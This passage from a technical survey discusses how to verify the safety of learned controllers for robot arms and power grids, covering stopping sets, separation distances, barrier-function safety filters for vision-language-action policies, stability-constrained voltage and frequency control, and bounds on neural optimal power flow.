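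Leaving the speeds out of the model halves the number of state variables. The model becomes q̇ = u, where the command u is a list of joint speeds that a separate low-level controller has to produce. This is an assume-guarantee contract between the two controllers. Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, use this model for a seven-joint arm and point out that its guarantee extends to the real arm only if the low-level controller follows the commanded speeds closely enough. Seven state variables are still too many to cover with a grid, so the remaining computation has to be done while the arm is moving, for its current state.

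### States from which the arm can still stop

Unlike an aircraft, an arm bolted to the floor can stay where it is indefinitely. Engineers can therefore replace the maximal controlled invariant set with a smaller set that is much easier to work with, made up of the states from which the arm can brake to a standstill without hitting anything.

This *stopping set* is controlled invariant because after a moment of braking from any state in it, the rest of the braking is still safe, and once the arm has stopped, it stays still. A computer can test whether the current state belongs to the set by calculating one braking movement and checking it for collisions, without computing the whole set in advance. The set excludes states in which the arm is moving too fast to stop in time but could still swerve around the obstacle, so this approach gives up some speed for a simple test.

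A person nearby complicates the test because the person can move while the arm is braking. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, handle this for a six-joint arm on a workbench. A learned policy chooses target angles for the joints, for example five times a second. A safety layer runs at a much higher rate, for example 250 times a second, and repeats these steps:

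1. It plans the next short piece of the movement towards the target, followed by a braking movement.
2. It encloses each link of the arm in a *capsule*, a cylinder with rounded ends, large enough to contain the link's whole motion until the arm has stopped.
3. It encloses everywhere the person's body could be by then in capsules too.
4. If no capsule of the arm touches one of the person's, the arm carries out the short piece. Otherwise it carries out the braking movement that passed the check in the previous round.

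The arm starts at rest and always has a checked braking movement in reserve, so the safety argument extends by induction to unlimited time. The braking movement slows the arm along its planned path, which saves computation. Braking may use the full acceleration the manufacturer permits, while ordinary movements keep to lower limits.

The proof assumes that no part of the person moves faster than 2 m/s, that the system measures the person's position to within a known error, and that the arm follows its planned path exactly. Thumm and Althoff mention an existing extension for arms that deviate from the path. The proof guarantees that the arm is stationary before any contact, but a person can still walk into it.

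Thumm and Althoff tested the method only in simulation, using recorded human movements. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the approach to a real six-joint arm working near people. It also changed how the safety layer replaces unsafe actions, so that the arm brakes less often.

### How much distance a person needs

The distance at which the arm has to start braking is a sum of simple terms. Let v_h be the person's speed towards the robot, v_r the robot's speed towards the person, T_r the time the system takes to react and T_s the time the robot takes to stop. The required separation is

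S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

The person keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes. The robot keeps its speed while it reacts, then travels its stopping distance B. The allowance C accounts for errors in the measured positions and, for some sensors, how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot brakes from 1.0 m/s to a stop in 0.3 seconds. Training might produce a policy that runs the robot at 2.0 m/s because this finishes the job sooner. At the same deceleration, braking then takes twice as long and covers four times the distance.

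| | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 2.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 0.64 m | 1.12 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| Stopping distance | 0.15 m | 0.60 m |
| Separation before allowances | 0.89 m | 1.92 m |

If the person can move at 2 m/s, as Thumm and Althoff assume, the totals rise to 1.05 and 2.20 metres. The faster policy may therefore be slower in practice, because it has to brake for people more than twice as far away.

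For a person walking at 1.6 m/s, the formula can also give the highest speed that each gap d allows:

0.15v² + 0.58v + 0.16 ≤ d

A robot half a metre from the person may move at about 0.5 m/s, and it must have stopped by the time the gap is 0.16 metres. Like the braking rule for the cart, this rule has only two variables, gap and speed. If a network outputs a speed limit and its inputs include the measured gap, a verifier could check the network against this rule directly, even though the arm has 14 state variables.

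The formula treats the robot as a single point approaching along a line. On a real arm, the elbow may be closer to the person than the gripper is, and may be moving in another direction. Thumm and Althoff's method uses capsules to account for this, so the arm can pass closer to a person when it is moving away.

### Verifying neural barrier functions

Engineers who want a larger safe set than the stopping set can train a neural network B as a control barrier function. For a plant of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition on B's rate of change is

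∇B(x)·f(x) + max over u of ∇B(x)·g(x)u + αB(x) ≥ 0

for every state with B(x) ≥ 0. Here ∇B, the gradient, lists how fast B changes along each state variable, and α is a positive constant.

The expression contains a maximum over infinitely many commands, but the command enters it linearly, so the best command always lies at a corner of the permitted range. Li and colleagues therefore compare only the corners. For seven motors, each with an upper and a lower limit, the range has 2⁷ = 128 corners. When the limits are independent, a program can instead choose the better limit for each motor separately.

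Bounding the gradient is harder, because ordinary bound propagation encloses only a network's outputs. Earlier verifiers based on branch and bound, such as the one in *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023), bounded the gradient inside the training loop. Methods of this kind had worked only for ReLU networks, whose gradient is constant within each linear region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends gradient bounding to smooth networks. The gradient is a product with one factor per layer, and the method bounds each factor above and below by linear functions, then does the same for the products.

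The method divides the states into *simplices*, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. For each simplex, the program tries to prove the condition and then to refute it. If it can do neither, it cuts the simplex in half across its longest edge and tries again. It makes most of these cuts near the boundary of the safe set and where the condition barely holds.

The method verified all six test barriers on a desktop computer. Four took less than half a minute each, and the one with the largest network (hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons) took 145 seconds. The general-purpose solver dReal needed more than 10 minutes on a problem that the method solved in 1.7 seconds.

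None of the tests involves a robot arm. The closest are a three-state aircraft avoiding an obstacle and a four-state cart balancing a pole. The slowest proof, apparently the one for the cart, took 36 minutes and required checking about 3 million simplices, while none of the others required more than about 25,000. If each further state multiplied the number of simplices by only ten, an arm with 14 states would need 3 × 10¹⁶, which would take about 700,000 years to check at the same rate. A modern graphics processor would be much faster than the one in the study, but still far too slow. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verifies a related kind of certificate by branch and bound, also warns that the computation can become intractable as the number of states grows.

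Engineers who use a verified barrier with a learned controller must still either prove that the controller always chooses a safe command or correct its commands while the robot is running. On robot arms, they have mostly corrected the commands, using barriers that a program builds from the shapes of the obstacles.

### Contact

So far, any contact has counted as an accident, but industrial robots have to grip, push and insert parts. When the tool touches a surface, the forces on the arm change within milliseconds, and a model that was accurate while the arm moved freely no longer is.

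There is little time between contact and peak force. Suppose a tool with an effective mass m of 5 kilograms meets a surface at v = 0.1 m/s, and the surface acts as a spring with stiffness k. With no further push from the motors, the force peaks at v√(km) after (π/2)√(m/k) seconds.

| Surface | Stiffness | Peak force | Time to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foam | 1,000 N/m | 7 N | 0.11 s |
| Stiff metal part | 100,000 N/m | 71 N | 0.011 s |

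A controller that issues a command every 0.05 seconds cannot respond to contact with a metal part before the force has peaked. The contact force depends mainly on the tool's speed on arrival, so the limit has to apply to that speed. *Learning Force Control for Contact-rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-controlled Robots* (2020) describes a weaker alternative, a safety layer that checks some limits before each movement but checks the contact force only afterwards and ends the run if the force was too high.

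Contact also multiplies the number of cases in a proof. At each point where two objects may touch, they can be apart, touching without sliding, or sliding, and each case has its own equations. A part held at four points by a gripper and resting on four corners has eight such points, which gives up to 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. Many of these never occur, as with combinations of on and off states in ReLU neurons, but a verifier has to rule them out. Rigid impacts also cause sudden jumps in velocity, and the usual condition on a barrier function assumes smooth motion.

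Engineers can prove that a robot's contact force will stay within a limit when they know the surface well. In *Safe Autonomous Environmental Contact for Soft Robots using Control Barrier Functions*, Dickson, Pacheco Garcia and colleagues (2025) limit the force that a soft, air-driven arm applies to its surroundings. They assume that the shape and stiffness of the surroundings are known, and convert the force limit into a limit on the position of the arm's tip. For example, if a surface has a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, a force limit of 10 N means that the tip may press in by at most 1 cm. A barrier function keeps the tip within that limit, and in tests on a physical arm the forces stayed within bounds.

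The result depends on the assumed stiffness. If the surface is twice as stiff as the engineers believed, the same centimetre produces 20 newtons. The arm's nominal controller was an ordinary feedback controller. A learned controller could replace it, because the barrier corrects any command it receives, but the engineers would still need to know the surface's stiffness in advance.

Even picking up an object can violate a formal definition of safety. Wilkinson and colleagues protect a held object by treating it as an extension of the arm. Their proof requires the object to be clear of its surroundings when the arm grasps it, but an object on a table is touching the table. The arm therefore starts outside the safe set, and the barrier steers it back in only as it lifts the object. Until then, the guarantee that the object will not hit anything does not apply.

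### Vision-language-action policies

Since the early 2020s, robotics researchers have been building general policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes how these *vision-language-action* (VLA) models extend networks already trained on images and text. OpenVLA and the π series are well-known examples.

OpenVLA has about 7 billion parameters and π0.5 roughly 3 billion. Both are more than 100,000 times as large as the largest controller with a proof in the comparison of closed-loop tools, the one for the cart with a rotating actuator, which has about 21,000 parameters. Another difficulty is that nobody can write down the set of inputs for a VLA policy, which would have to contain every image of every workplace, combined with every instruction a person might type.

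The policy's structure causes further problems. The containment check assumes a deterministic controller, but π0.5 generates movements by refining random numbers in several steps, so the same image and instruction can produce different movements. The policy also outputs a sequence of actions at a time and carries it out before processing another image.

The component that decides when to stop must also be faster than π0.5. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that one call to π0.5 took 343 milliseconds on a laptop processor, or 177 after changes to its configuration. If the robot in the separation example had to wait for a 343-millisecond call before braking, the separation distance at 1.0 m/s would grow from 0.89 to 1.52 metres, and it would grow further if the robot first finished its current sequence of actions.

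Researchers have left the learned policies unchanged and used a barrier function to adjust their commands before they reach the arm. AEGIS, the method in *VLSA* (2025), encloses the hand and each relevant obstacle in an ellipsoid and changes the commanded motion only as much as needed to keep the hand's ellipsoid apart from the others. It does not cover the forearm, which can knock over a glass while the hand is reaching for a plate.

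Agarwal adds ellipsoids for the wrist and forearm and tracks a hazard as it moves. Averaged over six simulated conditions, the filter reduced the share of episodes in which π0.5 hit the hazard from 66 to 27 percent and raised the share in which it completed the task without a collision from 29 to 50 percent. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

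These figures are test results, as Agarwal acknowledges. The barrier's guarantee assumes a stationary hazard, exact measurements and continuous control, but the system estimates the hazard's position from images and updates it only every few steps. The elbow and upper arm have no protection. When no command satisfies all the constraints, which is when a safe response matters most, the program passes on the policy's original command.

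Wilkinson and colleagues cover the whole arm. From depth cameras, their program builds a map of occupied space and solves Poisson's equation in the free space around it:

∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f, with f < 0

with h = 0 on every obstacle surface. The solution is positive everywhere in free space, so it can serve as a barrier function for an arbitrary arrangement of obstacles. The program places sample points on the arm's surface, with gaps no larger than a chosen ε, and enlarges every obstacle by the same amount. If the sample points stay clear of the enlarged obstacles, the whole arm stays clear of the real ones. Each point adds one linear constraint on the joint speeds, and a fast optimizer finds the permitted speeds closest to those the policy wanted.

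In simulation, the filter raised π0.5's collision-avoidance rate from 23.1 to 91.2 percent. The policy also completed more tasks with the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran the system on a physical Franka arm, with moving obstacles and people interfering.

The theorem rules out collisions if the map never underestimates an obstacle and the arm tracks its commands. In simulation, collisions still occurred in about 9 percent of cases, so the system must have violated at least one of the theorem's conditions. An assessor should ask which condition failed in those cases, because the theorem alone does not predict how often such failures will happen.

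### What engineers can check around such a policy

A property that depends only on quantities the robot can measure or bound is easy to enforce around a VLA policy, regardless of how the policy arrived at its command.

| Property | What the check needs | Possible without analysing the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angles within limits | Joint sensors and known braking ability | Yes |
| Speed below a limit | Joint sensors | Yes |
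| Distance from people and obstacles | Bounds on their positions and speeds | Yes, while the bounds hold |
| Force on a surface | The surface's position and stiffness | For known surfaces |
| The right force on a person | The person's body, posture and intentions | Not in general |
| The right object | A precise meaning for each instruction | No |

A joint limit works like the wall in the cart example. A joint moving at speed ω that can slow down at rate a turns through an angle of ω²/(2a) before it stops, so a few lines of code can slow it before it reaches the limit.

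Engineers can also aim to keep the force on a person below a maximum by limiting the arm's speed and moving mass. But a robot that stays within every limit on speed and force can still apply the wrong force for the task. For example, a robot that hands a heavy part to a worker must hold on until the worker has a firm grip and then let go. If it holds on too long, it pulls on the worker's arm, and if it lets go too soon, the part can fall on the worker's foot.

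The requirement that a robot choose the right object cannot be stated as a condition on the arm's state. A robot told to fetch the empty bottle may pick up a full bottle of solvent even though every joint moves correctly. Engineers can test how often a policy makes such mistakes, or restrict the arm to a tray that contains only harmless objects. The restriction replaces a requirement about the meaning of the instruction with one about the arm's position, which a barrier function can enforce.

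### Whether a certified stop is enough

A proof about the arm's network may seem unnecessary if the arm can always stop in time. Thumm and Althoff's safety argument does not depend on the policy's weights, so it applies equally to policies with 483 parameters and 7 billion, and it remains valid after retraining. They note that their safety layer works with any policy trained by reinforcement learning. The case for relying on such a layer is strong for an arm that moves an empty gripper through free space, especially since no verifier can yet analyse a network with 7 billion parameters.

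The case rests on the assumption that a stationary robot is harmless, which fails in some ordinary situations:

- An arm that has pressed a worker's hand against a table keeps pressing if it freezes in place.
- An arm that is supporting a part while a worker bolts it down has to keep supporting it, so cutting the power could drop the part.
- A gripper that holds a 5-kilogram part by friction carries 49 newtons of weight. If the arm brakes sideways at 10 m/s², the load on the grip rises to about 70 newtons, and the part may slip out and fly on.
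- A robot that balances on two wheels, like Attala's Segway, falls over when its motors stop.

Stopping also doesn't prevent errors that involve no dangerous movement, such as opening the gripper too early. A robot that stops whenever someone walks past may do so little work that its operators are tempted to widen the limits.

Engineers can meet some of these objections by choosing a different safe ending for each phase of the task. An arm with a heavy load might lower it onto the nearest clear surface, and one in contact with a person might back away the way it came. The stopping set then becomes the set of states from which the arm can complete that manoeuvre, and the same induction applies. But the manoeuvre takes longer than braking, needs free space and may involve contact, so the check at each step becomes harder.

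A proof about the network would help most in these phases. If engineers could show that a controller always keeps its load slow enough that gentle braking suffices, the safety layer would never have to brake hard. This property involves only the load's speed, its distance from obstacles and the commanded acceleration. Current verifiers could probably check it for a small network that controls just that part of the movement.

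## Power grids

A power grid has far more state variables than an aircraft or a robot arm, and its controllers are spread across hundreds of sites. Nobody can compute one safe set for the whole grid, so researchers prove narrower claims. They build neural networks whose structure guarantees stability, or they bound the worst error a neural network can make at a single moment.

The tasks that a learned controller might take over differ in how quickly they need a decision.

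| Task | Time for a decision | The network's output | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency control | Fractions of a second to seconds | Power from generators and batteries | Simulation |
| Voltage control | Fractions of a second to seconds | Reactive power from inverters | Simulation, and data from a campus grid |
| Line switching | Minutes | Lines and switches to open or close | Simulation |
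| Dispatch | Minutes | Output and voltage of each generator | Standard test grids |

*Reactive power* flows back and forth between a device and the grid during each cycle of the alternating current and delivers no net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

Grid operators already use machine learning routinely to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, but people and conventional software still make the decisions. The studies of learned control have not tested it on a public grid. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) comes closest to a trial, evaluating voltage controllers for the microgrid of the University of California, San Diego, with operational data from the campus. Recorded data show only how voltages behaved under the commands given at the time, so testing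 other commands still requires a model. The French grid operator RTE has run public competitions in line switching on simulated grids.

### Too many states for one safe set

Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, use a fairly simple model of a transmission grid. Each *bus*, or node, with a generator contributes three states, and each bus with only a load contributes one, except for a single reference bus. A grid with 118 buses, 54 of them with generators, then has

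3 × 54 + 64 − 1 = 225 states

A Hamilton-Jacobi grid would need about 5 × 10⁶⁷ points, even with only two per axis. National power grids have thousands of buses, and a more realistic model adds states for voltage regulators and inverters.

The equations also have an awkward form. When a generator changes its output, the voltages along the lines adjust almost instantly until power balances at every bus. The model therefore has two parts:

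ẋ = f(x, y, u)

0 = g(x, y, u)

Here x contains the slower states, such as generator speeds, and y contains the voltages, which have to satisfy the second equation at every moment. That equation may have several solutions or none. Suppose a source at voltage 1 feeds a load P through a line with reactance X, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. All quantities are fractions of a nominal value. If the load draws no reactive power, its voltage v satisfies

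v²(1 − v²) = X²P²

For XP = 0.4, the voltage can be 0.894 or 0.447. Above XP = 0.5 there is no solution, and the voltage collapses. Engineers therefore can't append the grid to a controller as one more layer, as they could with the car. Han and colleagues treat the balance at generator buses as a very fast differential equation so they don't have to solve for it, which is why these buses have three states instead of two.

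Inverters complicate verification because their behaviour depends on software that manufacturers usually treat as a trade secret. A manufacturer may supply a sealed simulation program, but engineers can only run it on examples. Verification requires the equations, or at least reliable bounds on the inverter's response, and more computing power cannot make up for their absence.

### Stability from the shape of the network

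If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A learned frequency controller at bus i measures the deviation ωᵢ from the nominal frequency and withdraws power uᵢ(ωᵢ), or adds power when the frequency is low. The frequency then follows

Mᵢ ω̇ᵢ = pᵢ − Dᵢωᵢ − uᵢ(ωᵢ) − Σⱼ bᵢⱼ sin(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where M is inertia, p is the surplus of generation over demand, D is natural damping and the last term is the power flowing to neighbouring buses.

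*Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) imposes one requirement on the network at each bus. Its output must be an increasing function of the deviation and must be zero when the deviation is zero. This is enough for a Lyapunov argument that covers the whole grid. Suppose the grid has a resting point at which every bus has the same frequency deviation ω*. Let V be the kinetic energy of the departures from that point plus the energy stored in the lines. Without losses, the power that leaves one end of a line arrives at the other, so the line terms cancel and

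dV/dt = −Σ Dᵢ(ωᵢ − ω*)² − Σ (ωᵢ − ω*)(uᵢ(ωᵢ) − uᵢ(ω*))

If every uᵢ is increasing, the two factors in the last sum always have the same sign, so V never rises. Each controller can meet this condition without information about the other controllers or the grid's layout, and the whole grid is stable if they all do. This holds for any weights that keep the functions increasing, so the trained controllers need no further verification of stability.

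Building such a network is straightforward. For positive deviations it can compute

u(ω) = Σ wⱼ ReLU(ω − cⱼ)

with thresholds c₁ = 0 < c₂ < c₃ and so on. Beyond the third threshold the slope is w₁ + w₂ + w₃, so the function increases as long as every such running total is positive. Weights of 3, −2 and 4 give slopes of 3, 1 and 5, which is acceptable. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) uses the same kind of network in a controller that acts on an accumulated error, and notes that these inequalities are not trivial to enforce during training. One solution is to train the slopes, written as exponentials so that they stay positive, and calculate the weights from them.

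In the 2020 study's simulations, the resulting controllers performed better than the usual linear ones, and controllers learned without the requirement were sometimes unstable.

Stability is a weaker property than safety, however. Suppose a 50 Hz grid loses 5 percent of its generation, and each 1 percent fall in frequency reduces demand by 1 percent. A controller with a slope of 20 lets the frequency settle

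0.05/(1 + 20) × 50 = 0.12 Hz

below nominal. A controller with a slope of 0.01 also satisfies the requirement, but the frequency settles almost 2.5 Hz too low, far outside the normal range. An assessor would still need a bound on the fall, for example a level set of V that fits inside the frequency limits. The stability result is also local, although *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* describes the set of states it covers as large.

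### A proof that depends on the feeder

Voltage controllers mostly work on distribution networks, which connect customers to substations. Most of these networks have no real-time communication, according to *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021), so each controller has to rely on measurements at its own bus.

Take one inverter at the end of a feeder, a line that runs from a substation to customers. Its voltage v is a fraction of the nominal voltage, and solar generation would raise it to 1 + d if the inverter did nothing. At each step the inverter measures v and absorbs reactive power k(v − 1), which lowers the next voltage by X times that amount:

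v′ − 1 = d − Xk(v − 1)

With X = 0.1 and k = 6, the factor Xk is 0.6. The voltage overshoots its resting point at every step, but each deviation from that point is only 0.6 times as large as the one before. The operator then switches the inverter to a longer feeder with X = 0.25. The factor becomes 1.5, so the deviations grow. For d = 0.05, the voltages are:

| Step | X = 0.1 | X = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
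| 0 | 1.050 | 1.050 |
| 1 | 1.020 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 1.038 | 1.088 |
| 3 | 1.027 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 1.034 | 1.172 |

On a real feeder, the inverter would reach its power limit, and the voltage would keep swinging instead of growing forever. The network's weights are the same in both columns. The stability proof for the short feeder is still correct but no longer applies to the plant.

This controller is an increasing function that passes through the origin, so it meets the requirement from frequency control. It fails because it acts in steps, whereas the frequency argument assumes continuous action. If the inverter moves only a fraction α of the way to its new reactive power at each step, the factor becomes

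1 − α(1 + Xk)

For very small α, this value is between 0 and 1 for any slope, as in the continuous case. With α = 0.5, it is 0.2 on the short feeder and −0.25 on the long one, so the inverter is stable on both.

Another remedy is to limit the slope. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* designs networks that satisfy such a limit whatever weights training produces. In its case studies, these networks outperformed both linear controllers and unconstrained networks. In the feeder example, the slope must stay below 1/X, which is 10 on the short feeder and 4 on the long one. A slope of 3.6 is stable on both but corrects the voltage less than a slope of 6 does. On the short feeder, the voltage settles 3.7 percent above nominal instead of 3.1 percent.

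A stable controller can also fail the containment check. Suppose the voltage must stay within 10 percent of nominal, and d can take any value from −0.05 to 0.05 at each step. On the short feeder with k = 6, a range of ±r is invariant only if

0.05 + 0.6r ≤ r

so r must be at least 0.125. Disturbances that alternate in time with the controller can therefore push the voltage outside its limits, although an inverter that did nothing would keep it within 5 percent. Clouds rarely produce such a pattern, so engineers could add a limit on how fast d changes. That makes the previous disturbance an additional state.

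When several inverters share a feeder, each one affects the voltages of the others. Earlier methods required every inverter's controller to be increasing by itself. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* requires this only of the controllers as a group. For any two sets of voltages v and w, a controller π that computes all the reactive powers must satisfy

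(v − w)·(π(v) − π(w)) ≥ 0

Suppose the voltages at two buses are a and b above nominal, and their inverters absorb 2a + b and a + 2b. The sum a(2a + b) + b(a + 2b) equals a² + b² + (a + b)², which is never negative, so the pair passes the test. Each inverter also helps when only its neighbour's voltage is high, which it could not do without communication.

### A learned energy function

In the feeder example, one number describes the grid, but changing a transmission grid's layout changes the equations at many buses. Han and colleagues point out that any such change invalidates earlier neural Lyapunov functions. They therefore learned an *energy function*, a type of Lyapunov function for grids, that engineers can reassemble for a new layout.

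The method uses nine small neural networks, one for each type of bus, line or pair of buses. To analyse a grid, a program applies the appropriate network to each component, adds the results and divides by the number of states. Three of the networks only correct terms of a known energy formula, and the other six learn their terms from scratch. The weights stay the same when the grid gains or loses a line.

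The strength of the evidence depends on the size of the grid:

- On small grids, with 6 to 15 buses at the start, a solver searched all states and parameters within set ranges for a violation. This is a formal check.
- On medium grids, with 50 to 99 buses at the start, the researchers only sampled states and parameters.
- For the final validation they used 50 small and 100 large layouts that had played no part in training. The large grids had at least 200 buses, and each received 100 million samples.

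The validation failed three times. After each failure, they added slightly larger grids to the training set and continued, until the function passed.

Han and colleagues argue that success on enough small and medium grids makes the guarantee for medium grids almost certain. Some transfer is reasonable to expect, since the same networks appear in every grid, but no theorem proves it. A hundred million samples can cover every combination of high and low values for at most 26 variables, whereas a 200-bus grid has at least 199 states.

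The formal check also allows the energy to rise slightly near the resting point, so a grid could pass the check without settling exactly there. This tolerance serves the same purpose as the one Li and colleagues use when they check a Lyapunov condition with a verifier.

Han and colleagues tested the function by simulating 1,000 short circuits, each lasting 0.1 seconds, on each of four grids with 5, 14, 39 and 118 buses. They chose cases in which the grid recovered, and the energy condition held within its tolerance throughout. On the 5-bus grid, the learned function also covered a larger region of stable states than the known formula did.

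This work certifies a grid without a learned controller. To verify such a controller, engineers would have to add its commands to the equations, then retrain and recheck the energy function. The model also omits line losses and holds voltage magnitudes constant.

For microgrids, Han and colleagues used a different model, which includes inverters and lets voltages vary, and learned a condition that each bus can check from its own settings and the lines attached to it. If every bus meets the condition, the microgrid should recover from small disturbances, though they tested this only by sampling. When all the microgrid's settings are known, a standard eigenvalue calculation can determine exactly whether it will recover from small disturbances, so the learned condition is mainly useful when nobody has all the data in one place.

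### The worst mistake in a dispatch

Dispatch is slower, and it is easier to state as a verification problem. *AC optimal power flow* is the calculation that finds the cheapest generator outputs at which power balances at every bus and all voltages, line currents and generators stay within their limits. Solving it takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict a solution directly from the loads.

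The controller calculates each dispatch afresh from the current loads, so a bound on a single output is closer to what engineers need here than in collision avoidance. The exceptions are limits that connect one dispatch to the next, such as how quickly a power station can change its generation.

The verifier must find the largest violation of a limit over all permitted loads. Venzke, Chatzivasileiadis and colleagues did this in 2020 by encoding the neural network with 0-or-1 variables, and in 2022 Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis worked on guarantees for neural networks that model AC power flow. Adding the nonlinear AC equations often makes such encodings intractable. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, therefore used the verifier α,β-CROWN on test grids with 57 to 793 buses. Each load could vary independently between 60 and 100 percent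 of its nominal value. The largest grid has 503 loads, each with active and reactive power, so its neural network has about a thousand inputs.

They compared two designs. A *power network* outputs generator settings, from which a conventional solver calculates the voltages. The solver repeats its calculation until the answer settles, so a verifier has no fixed sequence of operations through which to propagate bounds. A *voltage network* outputs the voltage at every bus. Line currents are linear functions of these voltages and power flows are quadratic functions of them, so the verifier can bound all three.

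α,β-CROWN tests one ceiling at a time, so Giraud and colleagues repeatedly halved the interval in which the maximum might lie, for up to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 seconds on the larger ones. When the verifier ran out of time, they kept the last proven ceiling, which is valid but may be far too high.

They also trained some networks with a penalty on the computed worst case. The table gives results for the voltage networks, as fractions of the nominal value. Every column except the third is for networks trained with the penalty.

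| Buses | Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | Proven ceiling, ordinary training | Proven ceiling, with penalty | Proven ceiling for line currents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 793 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 2.12 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the ceiling. On a 400-kilovolt line, a violation of 0.35 would put the voltage 140 kilovolts outside its permitted range, so the ceiling is still much too high for a safety argument. Giraud and colleagues describe their work as the first verification of all operating limits for networks on grids this large, meaning that they proved a ceiling for every type of violation. In the table, only the line currents on the 57-bus grid have a ceiling of zero.

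Violations of the generators' own limits are easier to correct, because a program can clamp an impossible setting to the nearest possible one. However, the other generators then have to make up the difference, which changes the line flows that the verifier checked.

The predicted voltages may also fail to match the actual loads. On the 793-bus grid, the network trained with the penalty matched total active power to within about 1.3 percent, but the average error at individual loads was about 15 percent for active power and 28 percent for reactive power. The proof covers the predicted voltages, but the grid would settle at different ones. On short lines, small voltage errors can cause large errors in the calculated current. Across a reactance of 0.0002, a voltage error of 0.01 changes the calculated current by 50 times the nominal current.

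The power network avoids this mismatch because its solver balances every bus. When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of loads, the power network's proven violations fell almost to zero, while the voltage network's remained large. But the proofs for the power network cover only the generators, so it gives precise bounds on a few quantities, while the voltage network gives loose bounds on all of them. The voltage network was between 6,780 and 60,397 times as fast as a conventional solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

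VNN-COMP includes an easier version of the problem. Its power-flow benchmark checks loads in a small region around one load profile known to have a solution. The properties concern power balance, line limits, generator limits and voltages, and the networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters. The competition's file format cannot express sines and cosines, so the designers built the power-flow equations into the network. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 α,β-CROWN settled 91.3 percent of the properties, proving 58 and refuting 5, while PyRAT settled 56.5 percent. The designers chose the size of each region by testing whether a simple search could find a counterexample. These success rates therefore apply to local questions of moderate difficulty and can't be assumed to hold for the full range of loads.

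### Switching lines

Opening a line can relieve an overload elsewhere, because the power takes other routes. A grid with 200 lines offers 200 ways to open one line, 19,900 ways to open two and about 1.3 million ways to open three. Substations add further choices. If a substation has twelve connections and two metal bars to which each can attach, there are up to

2¹² / 2 = 2,048

ways to arrange them.

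These actions have no natural order, so requiring the output to increase with the input is meaningless. A small error in the network's scores can also replace the right action with a completely different one, whereas a small error in an acceleration command changes the acceleration only slightly. Each action also changes the grid's layout, and each layout needs its own safe set.

Operators must also run the grid so that it can survive the failure of any single line, transformer or generator, a rule known as *N−1*. Suppose three parallel lines, each with a capacity of 100 megawatts, carry 180 megawatts between them. They meet the rule, because if one fails, the other two carry 90 each. If a learned controller disconnects one of the lines, the other two again carry 90 each and every measurement is still within its limits, but the failure of either would now put all 180 megawatts on the last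 line.

The containment check therefore has to include grids that do not exist yet. For a state x, a switching action a and every single failure j, it becomes

Fⱼ(x, a) ∈ Sⱼ

where Fⱼ gives the state after the action and the failure, and Sⱼ is the set from which operators can still bring the damaged grid back to normal. With 200 possible failures, each action needs 200 checks.

Dispatchers have minutes to decide, so it may be better to check each proposed action than to verify the learned controller. If one power-flow calculation takes 10 milliseconds, testing an action against 200 failures takes 2 seconds. Testing every pair of lines that could be opened would take about 11 hours. The controller could instead propose ten promising actions, and conventional software could test them all in 20 seconds. These tests would show whether currents and voltages are acceptable once the grid has settled,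 but they would not detect a loss of stability in the seconds before it settles.

Switching can also invalidate the proofs for other controllers. The inverter in the feeder example, with a slope of 6, is stable only if X is below 1/6, or about 0.167. An assume-guarantee contract could require the switching controller to avoid any layout that breaks this limit. The controller could then switch to the longer feeder only if someone first reduced the inverter's slope.

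### The Iberian blackout as a test of assumptions

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published its expert panel's final report on 20 March 2026. According to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*, the panel found no single cause and described a rapid rise in voltage, a loss of voltage control and a cascade of disconnections. The published accounts do not attribute the blackout to a learned controller, but it shows which assumptions a proof about a voltage controller would have needed that day.

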